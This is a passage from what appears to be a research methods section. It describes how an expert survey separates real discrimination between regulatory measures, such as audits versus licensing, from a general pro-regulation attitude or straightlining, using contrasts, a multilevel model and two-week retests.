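The third expert adds ten points to everything. This leaves the contrast unchanged but shows up in the estimates for labels, so the survey can detect both discrimination and a general attitude in the same person. If the contrasts have a standard deviation of 40 points across experts, the standard error of their average is about 3.7 points. Researchers should also count how many experts have a clearly positive contrast, since a few large contrasts could produce a high average.

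A multilevel model then estimates the effect of each measure in each scenario, with a separate baseline for each expert. Comparing security standards with customer checks is an easy test, so the researchers also make harder comparisons, such as audits with licensing. They check whether experts who expected more from audits the first time still do two weeks later, and whether experts predict a suitably smaller reduction when audits have half the coverage.

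If experts can tell the measures apart, most would show a clearly positive contrast, and the differences in their answers between audits and licensing would persist after two weeks. A positive contrast without those stable differences would show only that experts can tell measures apart when the mechanisms are obvious. If a general attitude affects the ratings, experts would report cuts well above zero for content labels, and those who favour regulation in general would report larger cuts. If the contrast is also close to zero, the ratings probably reflect mostly that attitude. If the answers are flat but unrelated to support for regulation, straightlining is the likelier cause.
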